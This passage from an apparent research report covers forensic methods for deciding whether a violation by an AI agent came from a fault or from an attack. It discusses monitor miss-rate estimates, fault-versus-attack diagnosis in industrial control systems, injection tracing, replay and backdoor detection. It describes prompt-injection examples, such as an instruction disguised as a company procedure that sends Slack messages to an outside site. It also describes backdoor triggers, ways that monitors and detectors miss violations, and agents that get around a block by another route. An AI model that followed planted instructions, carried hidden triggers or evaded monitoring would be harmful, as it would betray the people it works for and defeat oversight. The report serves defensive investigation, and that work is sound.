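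The calculation assumes that a violation missed by one monitor is no harder than any other for the second monitor to find. That is unlikely if both are language models reading the same log. Suppose there are 200 violations, of which 100 are easy to detect and 100 are hard, and each monitor independently finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each would find 90, including 65 that both find. The calculation would then give a total of about 125 violations, with about 10 missed by both monitors, when both had actually missed 85.

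The estimate can also be too high. If one monitor specialises in network connections and the other in file changes, they will catch few of the same violations even if together they miss very little. Reviewers also have to remove false alarms first and consistently count either incidents or runs. Otherwise, Anthropic's four runs against one organisation could count as one violation for one monitor and four for the other.

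OpenAI's comparison with employees has the same weakness. If the monitor found everything the employees reported, the overlap equals the number of employee reports, and the formula gives a total equal to the monitor's own count. The estimate of missed violations is then zero, even if employees reported only a few conspicuous cases.

Anthropic's two searches also give an estimate of zero incidents missed by both. The first found three incidents and the second found four, including the same three, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4. But Anthropic knew about all four before it ran the second search, so the searches were not independent.

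Snowflake had three reasoning models review every trace in its evaluation, including those its detector had labeled harmless, and sent cases to people when the models disagreed. This could uncover violations that the detector missed, though Snowflake does not report how many it found this way. A violation that all three models labeled harmless would not have reached a human reviewer.

Random checks don't require two independent monitors. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first layer of monitoring to the next layer. The first layer is a set of simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms from them so that they miss less.

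If the next layer found two violations in such a sample, the estimated total for all the activity that had passed would be 40 violations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 145. If it found none, there could still be about 60. These figures include only violations that the next layer can recognise, so a company would also need people to examine part of the sample. If those people relied on the agent's own account, they could make the same mistake as the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's account.

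## How are faults told from attacks in physical control systems?

Engineers tell a fault from an attack by comparing records from different points in the system, because a single measurement often fits both explanations. Operators of power grids, water works and sensor networks faced this problem long before AI agents existed. They had spent decades detecting worn pumps and failing sensors when computer networks let outsiders produce the same symptoms. Control engineers usually use "fault" more narrowly than Avižienis and colleagues do, to mean a cause that involves no adversary.

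Faults and attacks need different responses. For *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) interviewed 19 people, including security researchers and engineers at steel and water plants. Eighteen had no method for telling attacks from faults. Maintenance staff usually handle a fault by repairing it while the process runs, or by switching to spare parts or a second production line. During an attack, the plant may shut down for hours. Mistaking a fault for an attack can therefore cause a needless shutdown, while mistaking an attack for a fault can lead staff to replace a healthy sensor and leave the intruder in place.

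Ahmed and colleagues also show pressure readings from two sensors in a water distribution test system. One sensor recorded a leak staged as an attack, and the other recorded a fault that resembled a leak. A statistical detector could not tell the attack from the fault.

### Residuals and a water tank

A residual is the difference between what a sensor reports (y) and what a model of the system predicts (ŷ):

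r = y − ŷ

A hypothetical tank has a floor area of one square metre, so 10 litres of water raise the level by 1 cm. A pump adds 40 litres a minute and a pipe drains 20. The level starts at 100 cm and should rise by 2 cm a minute, reaching 110 cm after five minutes. The controller instead receives a reading of 105 cm, so the residual (the reading minus the expected level) is −5 cm. If the alarm threshold is 3 cm, the alarm goes off.

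Write ℓ for any unexplained loss of water, in litres per minute, and s for the error in the reading, in centimetres. After k minutes the residual is:

r = s − ℓk/10

If the tank loses 10 litres a minute and the reading is accurate, the result after five minutes is −5 cm. The result is the same if the tank has lost nothing but the reading is 5 cm too low. The engineer has one equation with two unknowns, and watching for longer doesn't help if the error in the reading grows by 1 cm a minute, because the two explanations then match at every step. The equation also has no term for intent, so it can't show whether water is leaving through a crack or through a valve that an intruder opened, or whether a low reading comes from a drifting sensor or a forged message.

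Other sources of evidence can separate these four causes:

| Cause | Second level gauge | Display on the first sensor | Reading the controller receives | Drain valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 105 cm | 105 cm | 105 cm | Closed |
| Drifting sensor | 110 cm | 105 cm | 105 cm | Closed |
| Reading forged on its way to the controller | 110 cm | 110 cm | 105 cm | Closed |
| Intruder opens the drain | 105 cm | 105 cm | 105 cm | Open |

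The second gauge shows whether water is really missing, and the sensor's own display shows whether the reading changed on its way to the controller. Neither would help much if it shared a power supply or network connection with the first sensor, because one fault or intruder could then affect both.

If drift and forgery are equally likely to produce the residual, it doesn't change the odds between them. Suppose drift is 50 times as common as forgery, and the display disagrees with the controller's reading in 98% of forgeries but only 2% of drift cases, perhaps because the sensor recovered before anyone looked. The disagreement then has a likelihood ratio of 49, which makes the two causes almost equally probable.

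Even the full table shows where the trouble is more reliably than whether someone caused it deliberately. A worn valve can open by itself, and a faulty converter can turn 110 into 105 with no intruder on the network.

### When the physical effect separates the two

Sometimes the way a system moves is enough. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, considered attackers who tamper with the commands to actuators, the parts such as pumps and valves that act on the physical process. They described the system with this equation:

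ẋ = Ax + Bu + η

Here x is the state of the system (such as levels and pressures), ẋ is how fast the state is changing, u is the controller's command, and η is an unexplained push on the state. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how commands affect it. An attack α on the commands can push only in directions the actuators allow, so η = Bα. A fault f pushes in directions given by another matrix, E, so η = Ef. Engineers can work out E beforehand by analysing how each part might fail.

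A filter estimates η from the measurements. Roy and Dey then compute a "distinguishability metric":

M = (distance from η to the nearest possible attack) − (distance from η to the nearest possible fault)

A positive M indicates a fault, a negative M indicates an attack, and zero means that the two are indistinguishable.

In the simulated system, B is (3, 2) and E is (2, 5), so attacks lie along one line and faults along another. A fault of size 1 gives the push (2, 5), which lies on the fault line and is |2×2 − 5×3| / √(3² + 2²) = 11/√13, or about 3.05, from the attack line, so M is about +3.05. An attack of size 1 gives the push (3, 2), which lies on the attack line and is 11/√29 from the fault line, so M is about −2.04.

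Roy and Dey simulated one fault and one attack, and the metric, M, labelled both correctly once the filter had settled. For the first 0.2 seconds of the fault, M was zero or negative, so an operator who acted immediately could have treated the fault as an attack. The test was also easy, because the filter could measure every state variable, nobody had corrupted the sensors, a fault and an attack never happened together, and the model had no measurement noise.

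The paper also defines fault-mimicking attacks, which the metric can't distinguish from a fault. Its formula selects the attack whose effect is closest to the fault's. As written, this condition is too weak, because there is always a closest attack, even if the metric can tell it from the fault. In the paper's example, the closest imitation of the fault (2, 5) is a push of about (3.69, 2.46), for which M is about −2.5, so the metric would still label it an attack.

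The attacker must reproduce the fault's effect exactly (Bα = Ef) to escape the metric. That is impossible in the example but easy in many real systems. A jammed pump affects the water in the same way as one that an intruder has switched off. An attacker who can change every state variable independently could imitate any fault in this model.

### CyPhERS

Network traffic can provide the second source of evidence. Müller, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *CyPhERS*, combined it with physical measurements from a laboratory system that moves water around eight tanks. The data covered 20 staged attacks and nine faults, including leaks and broken pumps. CyPhERS works in three steps:

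1. It learns normal behaviour from about 57 minutes of ordinary operation and then predicts 50 values every second. Eight are tank levels, and the other 42 describe the traffic reaching seven networked devices.
2. It flags a value when the average error over the last ten seconds is more than 1.5 times the largest average error in a normal test period. The flag also records whether the value was too high or too low, and whether the data froze or went missing.
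3. An operator compares the pattern of flags, which Müller and colleagues call an event signature, with a list of known signatures.

| Tank levels | Network traffic | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| One tank too full or too empty | Normal | Leak, or failed pump or valve, at that tank |
| Two connected tanks abnormal | Normal | Leak or failure between them |
| Normal | An unknown device contacts one controller | Scan for weaknesses |
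| Normal, or tanks too full or too empty | An unknown device contacts two controllers that talk to each other | Someone is intercepting their messages |
| Readings frozen or missing | An unknown device floods one controller, and its partners' traffic changes too | Attack meant to disconnect the controller |

If the traffic is abnormal but there is no sign of malicious activity, such as an unknown device, the rules point to a failed network device.

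Müller and colleagues report that the signatures identified every type of attack and fault in the data. When an attacker intercepted messages, the network flags appeared before the tank levels changed, which could give operators time to respond. The study reports no error rates because some of the dataset's labels were wrong and some anomalies had no label. One label named a controller and a flow sensor as the victims of an interception, although those two devices never communicate. They matched the signatures by eye and had the labels available, so the test doesn't show how well an operator would do during an unfamiliar event.

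Physical effects also outlasted their causes. After one interception, a tank stayed full for too long in the next cycle. An operator who saw only that cycle would have found an abnormal tank and normal traffic, which is the pattern a fault produces. The leftover flags also made two real faults harder to recognise.

The method relies heavily on the unknown device, an extra computer the testers had attached to the network. An intruder working from the operators' own workstation would not add an unfamiliar address. If a technician plugged in a new laptop to repair a pump, its address might make the pump's failure look like the result of an attack. Müller and colleagues suggest that the system could also use maintenance schedules, which would help with the technician but not with the intruder.

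### Detectors at both ends

An attacker who alters both the commands and the readings can keep the controller's residual near zero. In the tank, the attacker could open the drain and add the lost centimetres back to every reading. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a second detector at the plant.

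The detector beside the controller computes the usual residual, the difference between the reading that arrives and the one predicted from the commands sent. The detector at the plant runs a copy of the controller on the real reading to compute the command the controller should have sent, then compares it with the command that arrives. Each detector raises an alarm when its residual is larger than ordinary noise would produce.

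A leak sets off only the first detector, because the plant still receives a sensible command from the controller in response to the low level. The intruder who opens the drain sets off only the second, because the controller would not have ordered that.

| Detector at the controller | Detector at the plant | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | Normal operation |
| Alarm | No alarm | Fault |
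| No alarm | Alarm | Stealthy attack |
| Alarm | Alarm | Fault and stealthy attack |

Xue and colleagues simulated a small drone with a fault, with an attack that hid its own effects, and with both together, and the alarms matched the table in all three cases. They also proved that, in a model without noise, an attacker who only adds signals to the commands and readings cannot hide from both detectors at once.

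The scheme failed when the attacker replayed old readings during a fault. The controller received normal readings from before the fault, so only the plant's detector raised an alarm, and the scheme diagnosed an attack but no fault. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding active tests, in which the operator disturbs the system slightly and checks the response. But one earlier active test, which varied the control signal to expose hidden attacks, could mistake a fault for an attack, according to *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues, 2020).

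The table also assumes that every attacker is stealthy, and the simulations covered only attacks designed to be stealthy. Suppose an intruder subtracts 5 cm from each reading in transit. The controller's detector picks up the mismatch. The controller then orders more water than the real level requires, so the plant's detector raises an alarm too, and the rule reports a fault that doesn't exist. If an intruder damaged the sensor itself, both detectors would receive the same false reading, only the controller's detector would raise an alarm, and the diagnosis would be a fault.

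### Comparing logs with measurements

Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, followed readings all the way into the software that controls small power sources such as rooftop solar panels. Their method compares the measurement at the device, the network packet that carried it and the log of the control program. It looks for three patterns:

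- If all three records agree but the value is abnormal, the likely cause is a fault.
- If the packet differs from the device's measurement, someone has probably injected false data.
- If a value inside the program doesn't follow from the values that went into it, an attacker has probably corrupted the program's memory.

To check the last pattern, the method traces which program values depend on which inputs and draws the result as a graph. In the case studies, the method reduced the graph from 57 nodes to 41. An analyst then selects the part relevant to the incident, the software matches the patterns, and the analyst decides on the cause.

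Ahsan and colleagues worked through five cases with artificial event records. The measurement below is the one they call "magnitude", rounded to whole numbers.

| Case | Staged cause | Measurement at the device | Value in packet and program log | Values computed in the program | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fault | 1,972,302 | Same | As expected | Fault |
| 2 | False data | 1,156,740 | 1,430,308 | As expected | False data |
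| 3 | Memory corruption | Normal | Normal | Reactive power wrong | Memory corruption |
| 4 | Memory corruption | 1,243,590 | Same | Active power wrong | Memory corruption |
| 5 | Fault, with an altered packet | 1,972,302 | 1,896,739 | As expected | False data |

In case 4, the measurement was somewhat unusual and all the records of it matched, which is the pattern for a fault. Only the check inside the program indicated an attack.

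Case 5 is the one the analyst misclassified. The equipment really had failed, but an attacker changed the value in the packet by less than 4%. The records then disagreed, which didn't fit the pattern for a fault, so the analyst concluded that false data had caused the failure. The analyst was right about the tampering but wrong about the cause of the failure. An operator who accepted that answer might search the network for an intruder and leave the failed equipment in service.

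The device's own measurement was still evidence of the fault, because it was the same as in case 1, where it lay outside the range of past values. The method missed the fault because it counted an abnormal measurement as a fault only if the packet matched. Checking the device against its own history separately, and allowing for two causes at once, would probably have avoided the mistake.

A programming error can also produce the third pattern, a value that doesn't follow from its inputs, but none of the five cases tested such an error. The study shows how the comparison works but not how often it is right, because it used five constructed cases, relied on an expert's judgement at two stages and reported no accuracy figures. Ahsan and colleagues plan to build a larger benchmark with a company in the industry.

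### Do faults follow physical laws while attacks need not?

Taheri and colleagues argue that faults obey the laws of physics, whereas an attacker can design an attack that doesn't follow the way machines wear out. This difference often helps tell the two apart. If a tank leaks, the tanks it feeds run low too, but a careless attacker changes one reading and leaves the others inconsistent with it. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a valve and the flow sensor beside it. A failed valve changes the flow reading, but a failed flow sensor doesn't move the valve, so an attacker who wants a false flow reading to look real has to falsify the valve's state as well.

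An attack through an actuator, such as opening a valve to drain a tank, obeys the laws of physics because the water really does leave the tank. An attacker who forges sensor readings can also calculate values that are consistent with each other, or replay genuine readings recorded earlier.

Faults can produce readings that make no physical sense. For example, a dead sensor may report an empty tank while the pump is filling it. Ahmed and colleagues list several devices changing state at once as a sign of an attack, but a power cut can also cause this. Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that faults tend to be sudden and brief while attacks tend to be prolonged, but they did not test this. Roy and Dey point out that some faults develop slowly. The fault in their simulation would take nearly three hours to reach 63% of its full size.

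When sensor readings contradict each other, at least one is wrong, which could mean a broken sensor or a careless forgery. If they agree, the physical change they show may be real, or an attacker with a good model of the process and access to every relevant sensor may have forged them. Forgery becomes less likely as more independent sensors agree, because the attacker would have needed to know and control more. Agreement does not make it less likely that an intruder caused a real change, for example by opening a valve.

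### What carries over to AI components

Like the tank's residual, a blocked request from a coding agent could come from a fault or an attack, so investigators need another record. As with the tank, that record is best kept where an attacker would have to alter it separately. A company could compare the request the model wrote, the command the wrapper received and the traffic that left the machine. If they differ, something between those points changed the request, but it could be either a bug or an intruder.

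Case 5 also has a direct parallel. An agent can have a defect and read a planted instruction in the same session, so finding the instruction doesn't prove that it caused the violation.

The residual is much harder to transfer. Engineers can calculate the tank's single correct level from its area and flows, but no physical law predicts the correct output of a trained model, and many different commands might complete the same task properly. A learned profile of the agent's usual behaviour is only a partial substitute, because it also flags unfamiliar tasks. Running a trusted copy of the model on the same input, as Xue and colleagues do with a controller, could reveal altered weights, but the copy might share the original's defect or follow the same planted instruction. Engineers can also list the ways a pump fails, which gives them the matrix E, but nobody has a comparable list for a large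 model.

Prompt injection also breaks an assumption behind most of these methods, that an attack will involve tampered messages or an unknown device. An attacker can plant an instruction in a bug report that the agent has permission to read. The instruction can then reach the agent unaltered, with no unknown device involved and every record of the message in agreement. CyPhERS and the method of Ahsan and colleagues both treat the absence of such signs as evidence of a fault, so a similar tool for AI agents would tend to mistake subverted agents for flawed ones.

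The physics of a machine still applies when a model controls it. If a model runs the tank's pump, for example, the same equation predicts the tank's level regardless of why the model turns the pump on. An engineer can use that equation to find a leak or a false reading, but not to find out the model's reason for running the pump.

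## How can investigators tell a flawed AI component from a subverted one?

To tell a flawed AI component from a subverted one, investigators can change one possible cause at a time and check whether the violation still occurs. This often shows whether the cause lies in the component's files, in something it read or in the model itself. It is much harder to find out whether anyone put the cause there deliberately, which matters because an agent that followed a badly written page was not subverted.

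The tests an investigator can run depend on what they can examine. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data. Grey-box access covers logs, prompts and tool calls, but not the inside of the model. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. A company that rents the model behind its coding agent normally has grey-box access.

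Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm finds a suspicious document in the assistant's database, but the document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. The model's provider, which has the weights and training data, links the behaviour to poisoned training examples. A regulator can confirm the harm from the outputs but cannot tell whether the cause was in the model or in its inputs. The regulator then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

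One of the possible causes they list is a model that works as designed and still does harm, with no attacker involved. They have not yet tried their procedure on a set of real investigations.

### Checking files against verified copies

A quick first test is to compare the component's files with copies known to be good. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file, and changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash. If the hash of the deployed weights matches the one the developer published, the deployed file is the same as the developer's. Investigators can check the agent's code, standing instructions and allowlist in the same way.

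A match with the released files rules out tampering after release, but the released model may contain a defect or a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone trained into it. A match today also doesn't prove that the same files were running during the incident, because an intruder could have swapped the model and later put the original back. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, treats whether such a swap took place as a separate question for investigators.

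A mismatch could come from an attack, a routine update or an engineer's undocumented fix. The investigator has to find out what changed and who changed it. That is fairly easy for an allowlist, where one new line may explain the mismatch. Comparing two sets of weights shows which numbers differ, but not how those differences affect the model's behavior.

A company that rents a model from a provider can't compute a hash of the weights, and the provider may update the model without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record of which model, settings and retrieved documents produced a particular behaviour. They describe it as a missing capability, so for now most customers have to trust the version name they are given.

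### Tracing where the inputs came from

If the files match, the investigator can look at what the agent read. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes the key question as whether malicious content influenced a later tool call, a value in that call, or the agent's memory.

An agent may ignore an injected instruction, so finding one in the log does not show that the agent was subverted. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of recorded agent runs, has a separate category for failed attacks, because a detector that reacts to any injected text would wrongly report the agents in those runs as hijacked.

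An instruction can also be hard to recognise. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that got past another defence. The text described a company procedure for new staff that required collecting the messages from every Slack channel and sending them to an outside site for an audit. It had none of the usual signs, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions.

The agent's own explanation is poor evidence. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) warns its reviewing model that agents sometimes follow an instruction in a document but claim that the value they used came from the user's prompt. An investigator therefore needs a record, made outside the agent, of which tool returned each piece of text.

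*AgentTracer* (2026) reports one of the best recent results for automated tracing. Its method found the injection's entry point in 94% of 100 recorded injection attacks, which averaged four tool calls each. About 93% of the steps in its reconstructed attack paths were part of the actual attack. It outperformed five earlier methods on both measures.

But all 100 cases were attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how often the method would flag a harmless page when the agent was merely flawed. Researchers often plant the malicious text themselves so that they know the right answer, as *TracLLM* (2025) explains. But an investigator of a real incident doesn't know whether there is any malicious text to find.

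Failures with no attacker also need different tools from attacks. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that methods for tracing poisoned inputs do poorly at locating these failures, in which small errors may build up over many decisions. For failures in general, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites an accuracy of only about 14% for language models that read a transcript and name the decisive step. An investigator who runs only an injection tracer could wrongly suspect a page when a series of the agent's own mistakes caused the failure.

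Small errors in tracing can also mislead an investigator. *DriftNet* (2026) points out that a detector can label most steps correctly and still miss the entry point by one step every time. An investigator who then removed the wrong page would see no change in the agent's behaviour and might conclude that no page was responsible.

### Replaying the session without the suspect page

Suppose the company's coding agent read a web page about installing a library and then ran a command that would have downloaded a program from an unlisted host. The wrapper blocked the download. The investigator restores the session to the point just before the agent read the page, using simulated tools so that nothing reaches the internet. The agent then continues from that point 50 times with the page and 50 times without it. The results here are invented:

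| | Broke the rule | Kept to the rule | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the page | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Without the page | 2 | 48 | 4% |

The difference is 56 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39 to 69 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the page never prevents a violation that would otherwise have happened, then (60 − 4)/60, or about 93%, of the violations in runs with the page would not have occurred without it. The page probably caused the violation in the original session too, as long as the replay reproduces the original conditions.

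One run with the page and one without it would have shown very little. If the agent broke the rule 30% of the time regardless of what it read, such a pair would still show a violation only in the run with the page 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7). Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero doesn't eliminate the variation. He and colleagues did so and still saw occasional differences between runs, which they attribute mainly to providers sending requests to different versions of the model or its infrastructure.

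Removing the page also shortens the input and takes away information the agent may need for the task. A better comparison replaces the page with a harmless one of the same length. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, list this as one of four kinds of replay. The other three correct an error in the history, insert an error, or attribute the same text to a different source, such as the user instead of a tool.

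### When a replay is not faithful

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found that a restored session may not behave like the original, even when every saved file matches. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed script instead of a model to choose the actions. At a 5% failure rate, the restored copies behaved differently from the live run in 9 of the 24 states. At a 20% rate, they differed in 20.

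The saved states had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position made every copy match the live run. Before that, the copies of each state had always agreed with one another, so making more copies would not have exposed the problem. An investigator has to compare the replay with the original run or with a separate reconstruction of it.

The differences did not change the final score in any of the 24 states, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether the differences would affect a model's decisions. They also note that exact replay may be impossible with a provider-hosted model. In that case, the investigator can only check that the replays behave like the original system on average.

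### Finding the step where the agent went wrong

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, goes through the steps in turn. At each one, it keeps the earlier steps fixed and has the model make that step's decision again and continue, many times over. The last step at which a new decision still changes the outcome is the "point of commitment".

In Shah's example, a customer-service agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction, looks up the order, decides to give a refund and then pays it. The payment is the visible violation, but rerunning that step would change little because the agent has already decided to give the refund. Rerunning the decision might prevent it.

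The method can also replace a tool's result, edit the agent's history or substitute another model from a chosen step onwards. So far, Shah has checked the method's answers only on small artificial cases with known causes. The demonstrations used simulated tools, and the method does not cover real tools with lasting effects.

### Weakening the page instead of removing it

AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues, runs a similar test while the agent is working. Before each tool call, it reruns the agent with outside content reworded to sound less like an instruction. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ..." If the agent no longer proposes the call, or proposes a substantially different one, AttriGuard treats the content as the cause and blocks the original call.

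He and colleagues tested it with four models on AgentDojo, the benchmark in which agents encounter injected instructions. None of four standard attacks succeeded. When attackers knew how the defence worked and could keep adjusting their text, 6.6% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5. These results measure how well the defence stopped attacks and don't show how often it correctly judged the cause of a call.

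On long travel tasks with no attacker, the model Llama 3.3 70B completed roughly 20% fewer tasks with AttriGuard than without it. He and colleagues attribute this to the model's instability. Its tool calls changed between the original run and the rerun for no particular reason, which made AttriGuard more likely to misclassify legitimate calls as the result of an injection. An unstable agent can therefore look subverted when a test relies on a single rerun, so investigators have good reason to do 50 reruns.

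AttriGuard also excludes cases where the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a document. If a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, an attacker who can edit the file only has to add an item, and the agent would be doing what the user asked by completing it.

### Did anyone plant the instruction?

The 56-point difference is evidence that the page led the agent to break the rule, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted the command. The page might be a trap, or it might be an honest installation guide whose author used a download site that the company doesn't permit. If both kinds of page would lead the agent to break the rule in 60% of runs, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the replay doesn't favor either explanation.

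The investigator could run more replays with the page restored except for the command. If the violation rate stays near 4%, the command matters and the rest of the page probably doesn't.

The investigator could also change the user's request. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a replay with four conditions that pair the original request or a fixed substitute with the original content or a cleaned version. If the agent still runs the command when the user asks only for a summary of the page, it is following the page's instructions and not just using the page as information for an installation. One would expect this from an injection, although an overeager agent might also run a command from a legitimate guide.

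Evidence of intent has to come from outside the replay. The investigator can find out who edited the page, when they added the command, who controls the download site and what the program does. If the same account has posted similar commands on other sites, an honest mistake becomes much less likely. *PromptLocate* (2025) describes a similar investigation, in which attackers have hidden instructions in product reviews. By locating the contaminated reviews, investigators can identify the accounts that posted them, although someone may have stolen those accounts.

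### Comparing with a clean copy of the model

A clean copy is one the investigator has reason to trust, such as the developer's original release before anyone fine-tuned it (trained it further) for the company. Running the clean copy and the deployed model with and without the page can show whether the problem is in the deployed model or its input. The table gives invented violation counts for 50 runs.

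| Deployed model, with page | Deployed model, without page | Clean copy, with page | Clean copy, without page | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 29 | 3 | The page exploits or exposes a weakness that both models share |
| 30 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Something in the deployed model makes it respond to this page |
| 30 | 29 | 2 | 2 | The deployed model has changed, and the page is irrelevant |
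| 30 | 29 | 31 | 30 | Both models share a flaw, or something else in the session causes the violation |

In the second row, an investigator who tested only the deployed model would blame the page and might stop there. But the page could contain the trigger for a backdoor, or the company's fine-tuning may have made the model more willing to follow commands in documents. A backdoor would need an attacker with access to the model, while the fine-tuning problem needs only a training mistake.

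The fourth row is also consistent with an agent that is neither flawed nor subverted. If the user's request can't be completed without contacting the unlisted host, both models may break the rule because the rule is wrong.

An investigator who compares a suspect model with a clean copy needs good reason to trust the copy. If someone poisoned the developer's training data before release, both models would carry the same backdoor and the comparison would show no difference. The comparison is also impossible if the model is rented and the provider has withdrawn the earlier version.

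### Varying the context to find a hidden trigger

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. Researchers train a small model to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user whenever the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". That phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with the wrong answer is the payload. The model seems normal without the trigger.

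If a backdoor caused the coding agent's violation, the trigger was present in the original session. So the investigator should rerun that session from its complete record, changing one thing at a time, such as the project's name, the date, the language of the request or a comment in the code. Starting from a fresh prompt and adding suspicious phrases would be much less likely to find the trigger.

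A replay can still miss the trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models that behave well in testing but switch to harmful behaviour when the current year appears in their instructions. Such a model could pass a replay that uses an updated date. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several triggers at once, and others that respond to a topic, sentence structure or writing style instead of particular words. If 50 replays of a modified session produce no violation, that result applies only to the modified version.

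Finding an input that sets off the behaviour doesn't prove that anyone planted it. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) includes a separate verification stage because other odd strings can affect a model much as a real trigger does. In tests described in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), backdoored models also responded harmfully to words other than the planted trigger, so an investigator may find a working phrase that the attacker never chose.

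*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that compares a suspect model with a reference and lists prompts related to the suspect model's hidden behaviour. One model had a backdoor triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor. Investigators can use such a list to decide where to look, but not to confirm that a backdoor exists.

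### How well backdoor detectors work

The US intelligence research agency IARPA began the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in trained models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped test research teams' detectors on models the teams could not see. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model, and worked best on smaller models when clean models were available for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from misbehaviour to an input that causes it. It needs more computation but did better on larger models.

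The programme scored detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a clean one. A score of 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a 2024 round with language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1.0. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst result was close to 0.5.

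In an earlier round with question-answering models, less reliable triggers lowered the detectors' scores by a median of less than 0.05. The drop in 2024 was therefore not inevitable, and 12 models are too few to tell how common such a drop would be. But an attacker who can try many times may accept a trigger that works only occasionally, and the 2024 detectors were least dependable on such triggers.

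TrojAI also found weaknesses that nobody had planted, which Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans. For example, an image model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Detectors sometimes flagged clean models for such weaknesses, so a positive result may reveal a flaw instead of an attack. Reese and colleagues list AI agents and models with more than seven billion parameters (weights) among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all.

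Some newer results look better, but the tests are small. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. Even a rate of 1% would make most alarms false if only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor. An investigator who already has a violation to explain can assume a higher base rate, though nobody knows how much higher.

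*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that correctly labelled all three backdoored models in a blind test but marked all five clean models as "suspicious". In that test, a "backdoored" verdict was useful, but "suspicious" meant only that the scanner had found some anomaly. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) claims 92.5% accuracy and no false positives, but its detector was tested on only one backdoored model.

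Other researchers try to catch a backdoor as it activates by reading the model's internal activity. Reese and colleagues report that simple classifiers trained on this activity had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935 at their best layer. The average was 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites scores above 0.99 on other models, including for classifiers trained on examples without the trigger. An investigator might therefore detect an active backdoor without knowing its trigger.

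However, finding an internal feature that detects a trigger doesn't show that the feature causes the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. To show that a feature mattered, the researchers had to suppress it and see whether the model stayed in English, just as investigators can replay a session without the suspect page.

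### Weaker clues in the agent's behaviour

When investigators can't replay the incident, they may have only the log. One clue is whether the action would benefit an outsider. Sending source code to a stranger's server could benefit whoever runs the server, while a request to a nonexistent address benefits nobody. But a flawed agent may publish code in the wrong place by accident, and an attacker who only wants to cause damage may gain nothing visible.

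Another clue is whether the action fits the assigned task. An agent that starts moving money when the user asked for an email summary has probably taken instructions from somewhere else. A good fit is weaker evidence against subversion, because an attacker can leave a reasonable tool call in place and change only a detail such as the web address. *ActGuard* (2026) therefore looks for the source of the details even when the choice of tool seems normal. In the library example, installing software fits the task, and only the host is suspicious.

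An agent's behavior after a refusal may show what it was trying to achieve. If the wrapper blocks a library download and the agent looks for the same library elsewhere, it is still pursuing the user's task. If the wrapper blocks an upload of company code and the agent tries to email it instead, a planted instruction becomes more likely. An agent that invented an address may repeat the request or give up.

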